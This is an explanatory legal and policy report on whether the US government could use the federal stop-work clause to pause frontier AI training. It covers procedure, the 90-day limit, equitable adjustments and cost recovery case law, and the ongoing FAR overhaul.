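# Government contract stop-work orders as a paid pause for AI developers

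## Stop-work orders and the idea of a paid pause

A stop-work order is a written instruction from a United States federal agency that tells a contractor to halt some or all of the work under a contract. The power comes from *Stop-Work Order* (1989), a standard clause in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for most purchases by federal agencies. A halt normally lasts up to 90 days. The agency then either lets the work resume or ends it, and generally pays the costs the halt causes. Agencies issued these orders on an unusual scale in early 2025. According to the law firm Pillsbury, every contractor of the United States Agency for International Development received one unless it held a waiver.

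A paid pause for AI developers would use stop-work orders for a different purpose, to halt training runs at frontier AI developers. These are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and a training run is the period of computation in which they build a model or train it further. Some of them already sell to the government. Anthropic and OpenAI have both signed agreements with the Defense Department, as Tillipman describes in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026). If such an agreement let the government order a halt to training and required it to pay for the idle time, the government could pause a developer without a new law.

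In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to help build a plan for slowing AI development, as Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). Shortly afterwards, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a list of ways to do it in *How to pace the US frontier*. The simplest option is a temporary ban on improving frontier models, including those that a company uses only internally. The group regards this as a stopgap until better rules are ready. It also estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, so a 90-day stop would use up roughly a quarter of the lead.

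### Regulator and customer

A paid pause relies on the government's power as a customer, which comes from a clause the company signed and lets the government stop only the work it is buying. The government can also stop private work as a regulator. That power comes from a statute and can reach every company the statute covers, including companies that have never dealt with the government.

People also call some regulatory orders stop-work orders, so the name alone doesn't show which power the government is using. In 2025 the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management ordered Equinor to stop building the Empire Wind farm off New York and Ørsted to stop building Revolution Wind off Rhode Island. Neither company was building for the government, so there was no contract price to adjust.

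Regulators have also halted an AI product. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone (Perez, *The Law of Stop*, 2026). *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, adds that Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, under threat of criminal penalties. Access returned in stages by July 1, after Anthropic trained a filter against the bypass technique that had prompted the order. The order relied on export-control powers rather than Anthropic's consent. It restricted access to two finished models and did not address the training of new ones.

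Whether the government pays for a halt depends heavily on whether it acts as a regulator or as a customer. Under the sovereign acts doctrine, it owes a contractor nothing for losses it causes as a regulator. *Pause Patrol*, guidance for contractors that the law firm Morrison & Foerster wrote during the freezes of early 2025, warns that an agency might invoke this doctrine to avoid paying, even after issuing a stop-work order. The firm expects that argument to fail if Congress has provided the money and the administration simply prefers to wait, if the decision mainly targets the government's own contracts, or if the government customer itself took the step that halted the work.

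The government could order an AI pause as a customer or as a regulator. An order to one supplier under one contract looks like something a customer would do. A halt across the industry in the name of public safety looks much more like regulation, even if some of the companies have a stop-work clause in their contracts. The government might well dispute those companies' claims.

### The terms of federal contracting

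Suppose the Department of Veterans Affairs hires a company for $10 million to build a system that summarises medical records. The FAR supplies most of the contract's terms, including the clauses on payment, changes, stoppages and disputes.

The contracting officer has the authority to sign, change, stop and end the contract. If a programme manager at the department emails the company to stop work, the email has no contractual force until the contracting officer acts on it. An executive order or a White House memo does not itself suspend a contract either, Morrison & Foerster explain; authorised officials have to carry it out contract by contract. *Practical Tips for Surviving the New Administration's "Pause" on Federal Contracts* (2025), an alert from the law firm Wiley, therefore advised contractors who had read about a freeze in the news to keep working until an authorised official told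 them in writing to stop.

Contracts differ in who bears the risk of higher costs. Under a fixed-price contract, the department pays $10 million for the finished system, and the company absorbs the loss if its engineers take longer than planned. Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the department pays the company's allowable costs as they arise and adds a fee. During a stoppage, a fixed price stays the same while the company keeps paying its idle engineers, so the parties have to reopen the price. In a cost-reimbursement contract, the government is already covering costs, and the parties revise the estimated cost and the fee.

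An equitable adjustment reopens the contract's terms, changing the price or schedule to compensate the contractor for the effects of a government order. If the halt leaves the company with $300,000 in salaries it could not reasonably avoid and delays the work by three months, the contracting officer would raise the price by $300,000 and extend the deadline. The law firm Crowell & Moring tells clients they can generally expect some profit as well.

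Termination for convenience is the government's right to end a contract when the contractor has done nothing wrong. If the department no longer wants a summarising system, it can end the contract and pay a settlement. In a fixed-price contract, the settlement covers the work done, the unavoidable costs of preparing for the rest, and a reasonable profit, but not the profit the company had hoped to make on the unfinished part. Contractors rarely overturn a termination because they normally have to prove bad faith, and courts set a very high standard for that.

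Much federal buying involves no custom work. In a commercial contract, the government uses simplified standard terms to buy something the seller also offers on the open market, as when the department buys 5,000 chatbot subscriptions. Crowell & Moring notes that the stop-work clause is optional in these contracts, so any given one may not contain it.

Other transaction agreements fall outside the FAR. The Defense Department uses them for prototypes, and the two sides negotiate the terms. Tillipman gives an example from the AI industry: in July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded Anthropic a two-year prototype agreement with a ceiling of $200 million. The parties to such an agreement have rights to terminate it or to contest a decision only to the extent that they wrote those rights in, and they would have to write in a right to pause the work too. According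 to Morrison & Foerster, the awards that agencies began to suspend in early 2025 included other transaction agreements.

### Why a paid pause is attractive, and the main doubt about it

The first attraction of a stop-work clause is that the company agrees to its terms before any dispute begins. Anthropic contested the order of June 2026, but it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments. According to Perez, it argued that such a power belongs in a transparent and fair statutory process grounded in technical facts. A contract clause is no substitute for a statute, but it sets out in advance who may order a halt, for how long, and what the government will pay.

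Governments have few other legal means of pausing AI work. Perez surveyed forty instruments of AI governance in the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding requirements about stopping AI systems in only seven. Congress has passed no federal law for halting AI systems. A June 2026 executive order on frontier AI expressly states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or clearance of new models. OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6 that month at the government's request, but under voluntary agreements. Unlike such a request, a signed stop-work clause would not depend on the company's goodwill at the time.

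A stop-work order also takes effect quickly, because the contractor must comply as soon as it receives the order. Disputes come later and are mostly about money, since a contractor who disagrees with the government under a FAR contract usually has to perform first and claim afterwards. Tillipman treats this as a weakness when a vendor wants to prevent the government from misusing its product, because relief may come months or years later. The same sequence is an advantage for a government that wants training to stop immediately.

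A halted developer still pays for staff, equipment and reserved computing capacity that it cannot use. If the government covers these idle costs, the company has one less reason to resist the order or look for ways around it. How much this helps depends on what the company fears most. In *Who Can Say No?* (2026), Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a developer pausing while its rivals continue could lose years of work and its place at the frontier, and leave the world no safer. An equitable adjustment pays for delay and added cost, but it was never meant to compensate for a lost lead, and it would do nothing to hold the rivals back.

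The main doubt is that a stop-work order covers too little. The clause lets the contracting officer stop only "the work called for by this contract". In the example above, an order would halt the summarising system for the Department of Veterans Affairs, but the company could keep training its next general model with its own money. The clause does not apply to a company that has sold nothing to the government. Agreements of this kind bind only the parties who signed them, which is a large part of Tillipman's case against governing AI through procurement.

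### Whether anyone has proposed it

As of early October 2026, no one seems to have published a proposal to use the federal stop-work clause to pause AI training. The better-known work on AI pauses proposes other methods, but an obscure proposal may exist, since writing on the subject is scattered across think tanks, law journals and internet forums.

Lawyers looking for powers that the government already holds have tended to start with statutes. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024), written for the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, reviews such powers in order of likely usefulness. The first three it lists as promising are the Defense Production Act, the Export Administration Regulations and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. The order to Anthropic two years later used export controls. Perez, writing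 after that order, wants emergency authority to interrupt AI systems through the infrastructure they run on, which would also be a public-law power.

The AI Futures Project assumes that the federal government would enforce its options, though it allows that state governments or agreements between companies might work for some of them. It mentions subsidies as one way to steer developers. This idea is related to the paid pause, but the group does not develop it or discuss procurement contracts.

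Federal buyers have also been writing AI clauses for other purposes. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys on behalf of much of the government, published a draft clause for AI purchases. According to Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI procurement rules would introduce new disclosure and use rights requirements* (2026), the draft covered data rights, security, disclosure, privacy, portability and performance standards. After industry objected, the agency narrowed the text. The revised version, described in Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, would forbid training language models on the government's data. A purchase contract can therefore restrict a developer's training to some extent, but this restriction covers only the customer's own data and falls well short of a right to halt a training run.

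Rosenbacke and colleagues make the proposal closest to a contractual pause. It builds on Anthropic and OpenAI's promise in September 2026 to give outside evaluators the same access as an employee. These evaluators can inspect and warn, but they cannot stop anything. Rosenbacke and colleagues would make them supervisors by adding a clause to the contract that grants them access. The supervisors could then block a short published list of actions: starting a training run above a stated amount of computation, releasing a model above a stated level of capability, or letting AI agents operate outside a closed test environment. A pooled fund would pay the supervisors, so that no company paid its own. As precedent, they cite the New York clearing house, which examined its member banks and could suspend or expel them before the United States had a central bank.

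Their plan shares with a paid pause the idea that a company can sign away in advance its freedom to refuse a halt, but it differs in much else. An independent supervisor can order the stop, whereas the FAR clause gives that power to a customer. The stop applies directly to training, regardless of who is paying for it. Their proposed rules for such a contract cover evidence, duration, appeal and published reasons, but not compensation. To protect the first company to sign, they would have the stop take effect only once a set number of laboratories had joined. This addresses the fear of losing ground to rivals more directly than a payment for idle time would.

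Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that a laboratory facing a stop over a decision worth years of work could withdraw from the contract, restructure itself or move the work abroad, and they conclude that lasting oversight will need legislation. A company with an ordinary FAR contract has less freedom to withdraw during the contract's term, because only the government has the right to terminate for convenience, but the company can still decline to sign the next contract.

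## How an agency issues and ends a stop-work order

Two texts govern the procedure. The stop-work clause, *52.242-15 Stop-Work Order*, is part of the contract and binds both sides. FAR subpart 42.13, *Suspension of Work, Stop-Work Orders, and Government Delay of Work*, tells government officials when and how to use the clause. If an official skips a step, the contractor can hold the government to the clause but may struggle to enforce the subpart, which the government wrote for its own staff.

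Most agencies now follow a reworded version of the subpart, part of a rewrite of the whole FAR that began in 2025. The steps are the same in both versions.

### Before the order

The contracting officer first checks that the contract contains a stop-work clause. The clause is optional, and officers may include it in contracts for supplies, services or research and development that they award by negotiation, which means weighing proposals rather than opening sealed bids. If the clause is missing, the officer has no power under it to order a halt, but can ask the company to sign an amendment suspending the work or can end the contract.

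Cost-reimbursement contracts use a variant of the clause called Alternate I, which dates from 1984 and makes two changes. It refers to one termination clause, where the standard text refers to separate clauses for default and for convenience. It also lets the parties adjust the estimated cost, the fee and any other term the stoppage affects, where the standard text covers only the price and delivery schedule. Under the subpart, officers "may" insert the clause in general, but "shall" use it with Alternate I when they plan a cost-reimbursement contract. That could make the clause compulsory in those contracts, or it could tell officers which version to use if they want one, so the only safe way to confirm that a contract includes the clause is to read the contract.

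The officer should then consider whether an order is necessary. Under subpart 42.13, an agency generally issues one only if the work should wait for a government decision and the two sides can't feasibly sign a supplemental agreement, which is an amendment that both accept. The agency should therefore first see whether the contractor will agree to pause, and issue an order only if the contractor refuses or negotiation would take too long.

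Someone above the contracting officer must also approve the order. The subpart doesn't specify who, and it doesn't require any technical review. This is a sensible check for an ordinary purchase because it prevents a single buyer from idling a contractor at public expense. It is a weaker check on a decision to halt AI training, because the approver could be a procurement manager with no knowledge of the model.

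The clause doesn't mention this approval. It gives the contracting officer the power to stop work and requires the contractor to comply on receipt. A company that kept working because it suspected a missing signature would therefore breach the contract if its suspicion was wrong.

### What the order contains and what the contractor must do

The officer must issue the order in writing and identify it as a stop-work order under the clause. A letter that asks a contractor to "hold off for now" does not meet that requirement. The 90 days run from the day the contractor receives the order, not from the day the officer signs it.

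An order can cover the whole contract or any part of it. Suppose the Department of Veterans Affairs wants to halt development of its records-summarising system while it decides whether the system should also handle X-ray reports. Subpart 42.13 recommends that the order contain four things:

- A description of the work to stop. The department might halt all software development but keep the security monitoring of the records the company already holds.
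- Instructions on further orders for materials or services. The company might have to stop renting additional cloud capacity.
- Guidance on subcontracts. If another firm is labelling sample records, the order should explain whether to stop that firm, keep it on standby or let it finish.
- Other suggestions for keeping costs down, such as moving engineers to another project.

These contents are recommendations ("should include"), so an order that omits one is probably still valid. But if an order doesn't mention subcontracts, the company has to guess whether the department would rather pay for the labelling firm's idle time or pay to replace the firm later.

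A company that receives the order must immediately stop work and take all reasonable steps to limit the costs of the stopped work. For example, it can't leave twenty engineers idle for three months if it could easily use ten of them elsewhere. The order binds only the company that holds the contract, which then has to stop its own suppliers. Whether it can do so cheaply depends on its agreements with them.

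Soon after issuing the order, the contracting officer should discuss it with the company and modify it if necessary. For example, the company might explain that it is two days from finishing a conversion of the department's old records and that stopping halfway would mean starting again. The officer could let it finish the conversion and stop everything else. The order takes effect before this discussion, so the company can't delay the halt by asking for clarification.

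### The deadline at day 90

The agency should decide as soon as it can, and before the order expires, whether to cancel the order, terminate the work, or extend the order with the contractor's agreement. If it does none of these, the order lapses and the contractor must go back to work.

Suppose the company in the example receives its order on Tuesday, January 5, 2027.

| Date | Day | What happens |
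|---|---|---|
| January 5 | 0 | The company receives the order and stops the work it covers |
| Mid-January | About 10 | The officer discusses the order with the company and modifies it if necessary |
| April 5 | 90 | Last day for the officer to cancel the order, terminate the work or agree an extension |
| April 6 | 91 | If the officer has done nothing, the company must resume |
| May 5 | 120 | If the order lapsed on April 5, last day for the company to assert its right to an adjustment |

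The company has 30 days after the stoppage ends to assert its right to an equitable adjustment, but the officer may accept a later claim before final payment.

Ninety days is the maximum. The agency can cancel the order earlier, and the officer who drafts the contract can specify a shorter period. Cancelling an order requires the same approvals as issuing it, but an order expires without any approval. It may therefore expire before an officer who wants work to restart can get a superior's signature.

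Once a stop-work order lapses, the contractor "shall resume work" without needing further instruction. If an AI developer was training a model under a government contract and officials were still arguing about whether the model was safe on day 90, when the order ended, the contract would require the developer to restart training on day 91.

To extend the stop, the agency needs the contractor's signature on a supplemental agreement. In the example, a 30-day extension would move the deadline to May 5. Needing the contractor's consent gives the contractor bargaining power late in the period, because it can refuse or ask for something in return, and the agency's main alternative is to terminate.

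The agency can terminate the stopped work for its own convenience, or for default if the contractor has failed to meet its obligations. Either way, it must allow the reasonable costs that the stop-work order caused. Termination doesn't prolong the pause, because the order has no further effect once the work it covered is terminated. The company could then continue similar work at its own expense, which a frontier developer with plenty of private revenue may find acceptable.

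An agency might try to avoid the deadline by issuing a second order on day 91. Neither the clause nor the subpart expressly addresses this. In the agency's favour, the clause lets the officer issue an order "at any time". But the clause allows a further period only if the parties agree, and that condition would mean very little if the agency could keep renewing the halt on its own. The contractor seems to have the better argument where the second order stops the same work for the same reason. The agency's position would be stronger if a new problem arose or if the second order covered a different part of the contract.

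An agency can count on at most one 90-day halt without the contractor's consent. That might be long enough to test a model or investigate an incident, but probably not to write and pass a law.

### Which reasons justify a halt

Subpart 42.13 permits stop-work orders where a stoppage may be necessary for reasons such as an "advancement in the state-of-the-art", a breakthrough in production or engineering, or a realignment of the agency's programs. The first two probably have a more ordinary meaning than a reader interested in AI might assume.

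The subpart doesn't explain the list, but the rest of the procedure suggests that the agency is worried about paying for the wrong thing. For example, the Army might order 2,000 radios and learn halfway through production that another firm has developed a battery that lasts three times as long. The Army would need a few weeks to decide whether to redesign the radios, buy them as they are or cancel the rest, and every radio finished in the meantime might be a waste of money. "Realignment of programs" fits this reading too, because an agency whose plans have changed has to work out whether it still needs what it ordered. On this reading, a breakthrough justifies a halt because it could make the purchase obsolete. The worry about a frontier AI model is nearly the opposite, that the work has produced something more powerful than anyone planned for.

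A safety concern could still qualify, because the words "such as" show that the list contains examples, and the clause itself doesn't restrict the officer's reasons. How well a concern fits depends on its connection to the contract. If the summarising system left drug allergies out of patients' records, the Department of Veterans Affairs could surely stop work while it decided whether to fix the system or abandon it. Much the same would be true if the Defense Department were paying a developer to train a model and tests midway through showed it could break into secure networks. The department would have to decide whether it still wanted the model, and more training in the meantime could make the problem worse.

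The argument for a stop-work order is much weaker if the agency has no concern about its own purchase. Suppose the agency is content with its chatbot subscriptions but alarmed by the same company's private research. It would then be stopping work under the contract to influence something outside it. That looks like regulation, and the order wouldn't apply to the private research anyway.

A 90-day halt while government scientists test a model fits the requirement of a pending decision, because the test results will determine what the agency does next. The requirement is harder to meet if the halt is meant only to slow a developer down or to give Congress time to legislate, since the agency isn't deciding anything about its contract. But the requirement begins with "generally", which leaves room for exceptions, and an agency could usually describe its aim as deciding whether to continue. A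 contractor that doubted this description would still have to stop work before disputing it.

If the agency has already decided to end a contract, the subpart requires it to send a termination notice instead of a stop-work order. This makes sense for both sides, because a stopped contractor has to stay ready to resume, usually at the government's expense, while a terminated one can let its people go, cancel its leases and start settling its account. The rule became important in 2025, when mass terminations followed the stop-work orders for foreign aid.

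Under this rule, an agency can use a stop-work order to pause AI work only if the work might resume. If officials decided that a training project should never continue, they would have to terminate it, and would then lose whatever control the contract gave them over the work.

### The clauses for construction and for unplanned delay

Two neighbouring clauses also deal with interrupted work, and people can easily confuse them with the stop-work clause.

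The Suspension of Work clause (52.242-14) covers construction and the work of architects and engineers. It would apply if the government hired a builder to put up a data centre on a military base. The contracting officer can halt the work for "a reasonable period of time". There is no 90-day limit, and the subpart doesn't require a superior's approval. The builder can claim its added costs, excluding profit, only if the suspension was unreasonable, whereas a contractor under the stop-work clause can seek an adjustment for any halt that raised its costs or delayed its work. The suspension clause is compulsory in fixed-price construction contracts, so the government nearly always has this power over a builder.

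The construction clause is attractive as a model for pausing AI because the length of the halt can depend on the problem. But the contractor absorbs the cost of a reasonable suspension, which removes much of what makes a paid pause acceptable to a company. An order to stop building a data centre also wouldn't stop anyone from training a model in an existing one.

The Government Delay of Work clause (52.242-17) compensates contractors for delays that nobody ordered but that the contracting officer caused by acting or failing to act. It does not give the government power to stop work. Suppose the Department of the Interior has ordered custom-built sensors at a fixed price, and the contracting officer holds up the manufacturer by taking six weeks longer than promised to approve the design. The clause lets the parties settle the manufacturer's claim, provided that no other part of the contract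 covers the delay. The officer must also try to end the delay as soon as practicable.

Subpart 42.13 expressly forbids officials to use the delay clause as grounds for ordering a halt, so an agency that forgot to include a stop-work clause can't rely on the delay clause instead. The agency also shouldn't cause a halt quietly, for instance by withholding data the contractor needs, because the officer has a duty to end that kind of delay.

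### What the FAR overhaul changes

The government is rewriting the entire FAR. A 2025 executive order, *Restoring Common Sense to Federal Procurement*, directed officials to keep only those provisions that a statute requires or that are essential to sound purchasing. The FAR Council, which writes the regulation, first issued model texts. Agencies could adopt these immediately through class deviations, which authorise their officials to depart from the codified FAR for a whole class of contracts. According to Wiley's *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026), virtually all agencies have done so. The Council is now turning the new texts into permanent regulations through formal rulemaking.

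The first stage barely changed the stop-work procedure. Crowell & Moring's comparison of the old and new versions of Part 42 shows that the drafters removed a lot of other material, including whole subparts on correspondence with contractors, visits to their facilities and orientation after an award. They kept the instructions on stop-work orders but moved them from 42.1303 to 42.1003. In the new text, subpart 42.13 covers forward pricing rate agreements.

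The new version, in *FAR Overhaul*, keeps the reasons for a halt, the higher-level approval, the four recommended contents and the three ways to end an order. Most of the edits replace "shall" with "must". An exception is the rule against using an order in place of a termination notice, where "shall not" became "will not". The drafters changed the same words to "must not" in the ban on using the delay clause to order a halt. A lawyer could argue that they meant to soften the rule on terminations, but they were more likely careless, since nothing else in the passage points to a change of policy.

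The Defense Department, which now also calls itself the Department of War, adopted the new Part 42 on March 16, 2026. The Office of the Assistant Secretary of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 42* (2026) instructs the department's contracting officers to use the new text in place of the codified text until the department rescinds the deviation or the FAR incorporates the changes. This matters for AI because the department is a major customer of the frontier developers. The change doesn't directly affect prototype deals like Anthropic's July 2025 agreement, because other transaction agreements fall outside both versions of the FAR.

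Formal rulemaking hasn't yet reached Part 42. The FAR Council plans to revise the whole regulation through twelve proposed rules. It issued four on June 23, 2026, and four more on September 18, which Wiley describes in *FAR Council Issues Second Round Of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026). Those eight rules cover 36 other parts of the FAR, so Part 42 should appear in one of the remaining four. On November 9, Eric Ueland of the Office of Management and Budget described the overhaul as "in the middle of being completed", according to MeriTalk's *OMB Pursues Major Overhaul of Federal Purchasing Rules, Government Systems* (2026).

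The executive order called for requirements with no basis in statute to expire after five years. The stop-work clause is probably one of these, since neither the clause nor the subpart cites a statute that requires it. But under the rules the Council proposed in June, Wiley explains, the Council would periodically ask the public whether to let such clauses expire, and each one would stay in force until a further rulemaking removed it.

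A contract that already contained the clause would normally keep it until the parties modified the contract. However, the Council could publish a notice in the Federal Register that the government will no longer enforce a particular clause. This exception could be important for a pause that relies on the standard clause, because a future administration that opposed pausing AI developers might be able to give up the power across many contracts at once, without renegotiating any of them. An agency can always decline to issue an order, but such a notice would also stop agencies that wanted to issue one.

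The proposed June rules would also cut the time a contractor has to submit its settlement proposal after a termination for convenience from a year to 90 days, with any request for an extension due within 60 days. A company whose stop-work order ended in termination would have to work out the costs of the stoppage and the termination at the same time, and quickly.

The Council hasn't yet published its rule for Part 42, which may have the greatest practical effect on AI purchases. Each proposed rule so far has included a table showing which clauses belong in commercial contracts, such as those for chatbot subscriptions. FedScoop's *The government is asking industry to help rewrite how it buys technology*, an opinion piece from the industry's side, adds that an agency would need a formal deviation to include any other clause in a commercial purchase. If the Part 42 table omits the stop-work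 clause, contracting officers will find it considerably harder to include the clause when they buy AI products off the shelf.

The clause's number may also change, because the Council is considering moving every clause in the overhauled FAR to a new subpart, with numbers that begin 52.4 instead of 52.2. Anyone basing an AI agreement on the stop-work clause would do better to quote its wording than to cite it as 52.242-15.

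## What the government owes for a stoppage

The stop-work clause entitles the contractor to an equitable adjustment rather than a fixed sum. The amount depends on what the contractor can prove. Most of the law comes from disputes over boilers, barracks and dredging. Some of it concerns the clauses on construction delays and on bid protests (challenges to a contract award, usually by a losing bidder), which raise many of the same cost questions. Applying this law to an AI developer takes some guesswork.

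### What the contractor has to prove

To be paid for a halt, a developer would have to show that the order caused its losses. Under *52.242-15 Stop-Work Order*, it can recover if the order made any part of the contract take longer, or raised a cost "properly allocable" to the contract. If the developer's supplier of training data was already running six weeks late when the order arrived, the government would have good reason not to pay for those six weeks, because the work would have stopped anyway.

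A cost is allocable to a contract if all or a fair share of it belongs to that contract. The salary of an engineer who works only on the department's system is allocable. Even if the order prompts the company to switch off a cluster that was training its next commercial model, the cost of switching it off is not allocable to the contract.

The company must also have taken reasonable steps to keep its costs down. Inside Government Contracts' *Stop Work Means Stop Work Until It Doesn't* (2026) describes a dispute in which the Air Force argued that Wolverine Tube, a supplier of cargo pallets, should have incurred no costs once it received a stop-work order. The Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals (ASBCA), a tribunal for disputes over military contracts, held that the duty to minimise costs doesn't require a company to avoid them entirely.

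But Lauren Brier, a lawyer at PilieroMazza, warned contractors in February 2025 not to expect the government to cover 90 days of idle payroll, as Construction Dive reported.

In 2019 the ASBCA heard a case closer to an AI firm's situation than most. The Army had hired Advanced Global Resources (AGR) to provide IT support at a depot. Eight days later it stopped the work for about three months because the previous contractor had protested the award. AGR claimed $24,520 for the salary of a key employee it had kept on the payroll. In *Advanced Global Resources, LLC*, Judge D'Alessandris accepted that keeping him could be reasonable, but denied the claim because AGR had paid him to do nothing when it could have furloughed him or put him on unpaid leave. The Army issued the order under the protest clause, which has the same wording on adjustments as the stop-work clause. The ASBCA used an expedited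 procedure, so the decision doesn't bind later judges.

Contractors who adapted to a stoppage have done better. D'Alessandris contrasts AGR with Phoenix Data Solutions, which kept its employees working, cancelled travel and cut staff as the delay went on. Phoenix would also have owed severance pay if it had dismissed people. In another case, Raytheon STX and its subcontractors furloughed some employees, moved others to different contracts and made some take vacation.

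A senior researcher with nothing to do for three months might well leave an AI developer for a rival, so the developer has a reason to keep paying them. The AGR decision suggests that the developer should keep the researcher, find them other work and record its reasons.

Finally, the contractor must assert its right to an adjustment by the 30-day deadline. The clause requires only an assertion, so a short letter without figures might be enough. But King & Spalding's *Tools of the Trade* (2025), a law firm's guide to that year's terminations and pauses, treats the 30 days as the deadline for submitting the request itself, so a careful company would send at least a rough estimate.

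### Costs, profit and lost business

Direct costs, which a company incurs only because of one particular contract, are usually the simplest to identify. In *West v. All State Boiler, Inc*, Michel (1998) gives construction wages and equipment rental as examples. (Michel was a judge on the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for these disputes, and wrote four of its main opinions on the cost of stoppages.) An AI developer's direct costs might include wages for engineers it couldn't reassign, computing capacity it had reserved for the contract, payments to keep a subcontractor available, and the work of restarting.

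The amount the government owes for a stoppage can be small. All State was replacing the boilers at a veterans' hospital for $1.35 million when it found what it believed was asbestos, and the government stopped all work for 58 days. All State recovered $10,150 in direct costs.

Under some contracts that pay by the hour, the company can't bill for wages, overhead or profit when nobody is working. In one that came before the Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals, the hourly rates covered all three, but the contractor had built in nothing for idle time.

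An adjustment generally includes a profit margin on the extra costs of the stoppage, but it doesn't replace profit that the company hoped to earn from other customers.

Suppose the halt delays a product the developer had also planned to sell to hospitals, and a rival signs them up in the meantime. The developer has lost sales, but the government's system hasn't become more expensive to build. The clause covers added time and cost on "this contract", so it doesn't cover the lost sales or the developer's weaker market position. King & Spalding notes that the FAR also excludes consequential damages from termination settlements.

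Decisions on lost revenue are consistent with this. AGR's vice president testified that the company had sought new business to make up for revenue it lost during the stoppage. D'Alessandris acknowledged that a shorter period of work can leave a contractor with less revenue to cover its overhead, but held that the standard overhead formula doesn't compensate for this.

In *Corners and Edges, Inc. v. Department of Health and Human Services* (Borwick, 2008), a courier company claimed $13.6 million over an order worth $23,928, partly because it said the agency had increased its risk by millions of dollars. The Civilian Board of Contract Appeals denied the claim. The company also alleged bad faith, so the case does not clearly show how the board would treat a claim for lost business alone.

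A contractor can recover more than the contract price, though. *ASBCA Awards Contractor Over $11 Million in Settlement Costs* (Sterling and Parnell, 2019) reports that Phoenix recovered nearly four times the initial value of its contract. Phoenix claimed settlement costs after a long stoppage and a termination, not the value of lost opportunities.

An agency that stops work without a clause allowing it to may have to pay damages for breach of contract. D'Alessandris cites earlier ASBCA decisions that treat such an order as a breach of the government's duty not to interfere with the contractor's work. Under the *Christian* doctrine, the ASBCA sometimes protects the agency by reading a missing clause into the contract. It did this with the protest clause in AGR's case, because the FAR requires that clause in every contract. McBrady, Mathieson and Baek, in *Terminations, Stop Work Orders, and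 De-Scopes*, advise that the doctrine won't supply a missing stop-work clause in a commercial contract, because the clause is optional there. An agency that wanted to pause a commercial AI service would therefore need the clause in the contract from the start. Some commercial contracts contain it, including one that came before the ASBCA in 2014.

### From request to court

A contractor usually begins with a request for equitable adjustment, in which it explains what the stoppage cost and asks the contracting officer to change the contract. Some contractors never send one. CohnReznick's *Navigating stop-work and termination orders in government contracting* gives the usual reasons: the loss is minor, the request costs too much to prepare, or the company doesn't want a dispute with its customer. All three could easily apply to a frontier developer whose government contracts bring in a small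 share of its revenue.

No regulation requires the government to answer a request, Brier warned, so it can sit unanswered. The contractor can force a decision by submitting a formal claim under the Contract Disputes Act, the statute that governs most disputes over federal contracts. King & Spalding set out the main steps:

- The company sends the contracting officer a written demand for a definite sum within six years of the events behind it.
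- If the sum exceeds $100,000, the company certifies that the claim is made in good faith and that its supporting data are accurate and complete.
- The contracting officer has 60 days to decide, or, for a claim above $100,000, to name a date for the decision.
- If the company disagrees, it has 90 days to appeal to a board of contract appeals. Alternatively, it has a year to sue in the Court of Federal Claims.

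CohnReznick adds that a company asking for more than $2 million will probably also have to certify its cost data under a separate statute, and that government auditors may check whether the costs were reasonable.

A contractor must claim a definite sum, which is difficult while its losses are still growing. In a case described on Mondaq, an Army contractor called Mindseeker submitted two claims. The board treated the first as valid even though Mindseeker had called its papers requests rather than claims. It dismissed the second, which concerned future downtime, partly because Mindseeker hadn't worked out how many units of work the price change would cover. A halted AI developer could have the same problem if it claimed on day 20 for all the losses it expected by day 90.

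AGR's dispute shows how the process can go wrong. The company asked for an adjustment 23 days after the Army lifted the order. To settle the matter, the Army was willing to pay the idle employee's salary but not the overhead. AGR appealed before submitting a certified claim and had to start again. It got its hearing in July 2019, fifteen months after its first request. The ASBCA considers each case afresh and isn't bound by a contracting officer's offer, so AGR recovered neither the salary nor the overhead. Phoenix waited much longer, from a termination in May 2010 to an award in June 2018.

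### Head-office overhead

A company also has costs that don't belong to any single contract. Michel (1993), in *Interstate General Government Contractors, Inc. v. West*, lists accounting and payroll services, insurance, senior managers' salaries, heat, electricity, taxes and depreciation. The price of each contract normally includes a share of these costs. When the government stops work on a contract, the payments stop but the head office costs as much as before. The share that contract payments no longer cover is called unabsorbed overhead.

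The ASBCA devised a way to estimate it in 1960, in a case brought by the Eichleay Corporation. The Federal Circuit first approved the Eichleay formula in 1984, at least implicitly, and later made it the only permitted method for calculating these costs. It has three steps:

1. Contract's share of overhead = (contract billings ÷ company billings) × company overhead
2. Daily rate = contract's share ÷ days of performance
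3. Amount owed = daily rate × days of delay

All the totals in the first step cover the period in which the company performed the contract.

Suppose a developer agrees to build a system for the Defense Department at a fixed price of $40 million. The developer planned to finish in 275 days, but a 90-day stoppage stretches the work to 365. Over those 365 days, the company bills all its customers a total of $400 million and spends $120 million on overhead. The contract accounts for a tenth of the billings, so its share of the overhead is also a tenth, or $12 million. That is about $32,900 a day, or about $2.96 million for the 90 days of delay.

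The company's size doesn't change the overhead assigned to the contract if the ratio of overhead to billings stays the same. A developer with $40 billion in billings and $12 billion in overhead would also assign $12 million to this contract, because the contract would be a thousandth of its business. A large company with a small government contract therefore can't use the formula to get compensation for halting the whole company.

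A contractor can claim overhead only for the days by which the stoppage delays completion, which may be fewer than the days the work was stopped. All State's boiler work was stopped for 58 days but finished only 22 days late. The company received $718 a day for those 22 days, or $15,796, and Michel rejected its argument that it should be paid for all 58. If the developer in the example worked faster after the halt and finished only 30 days late, it could claim overhead for only 30 days.

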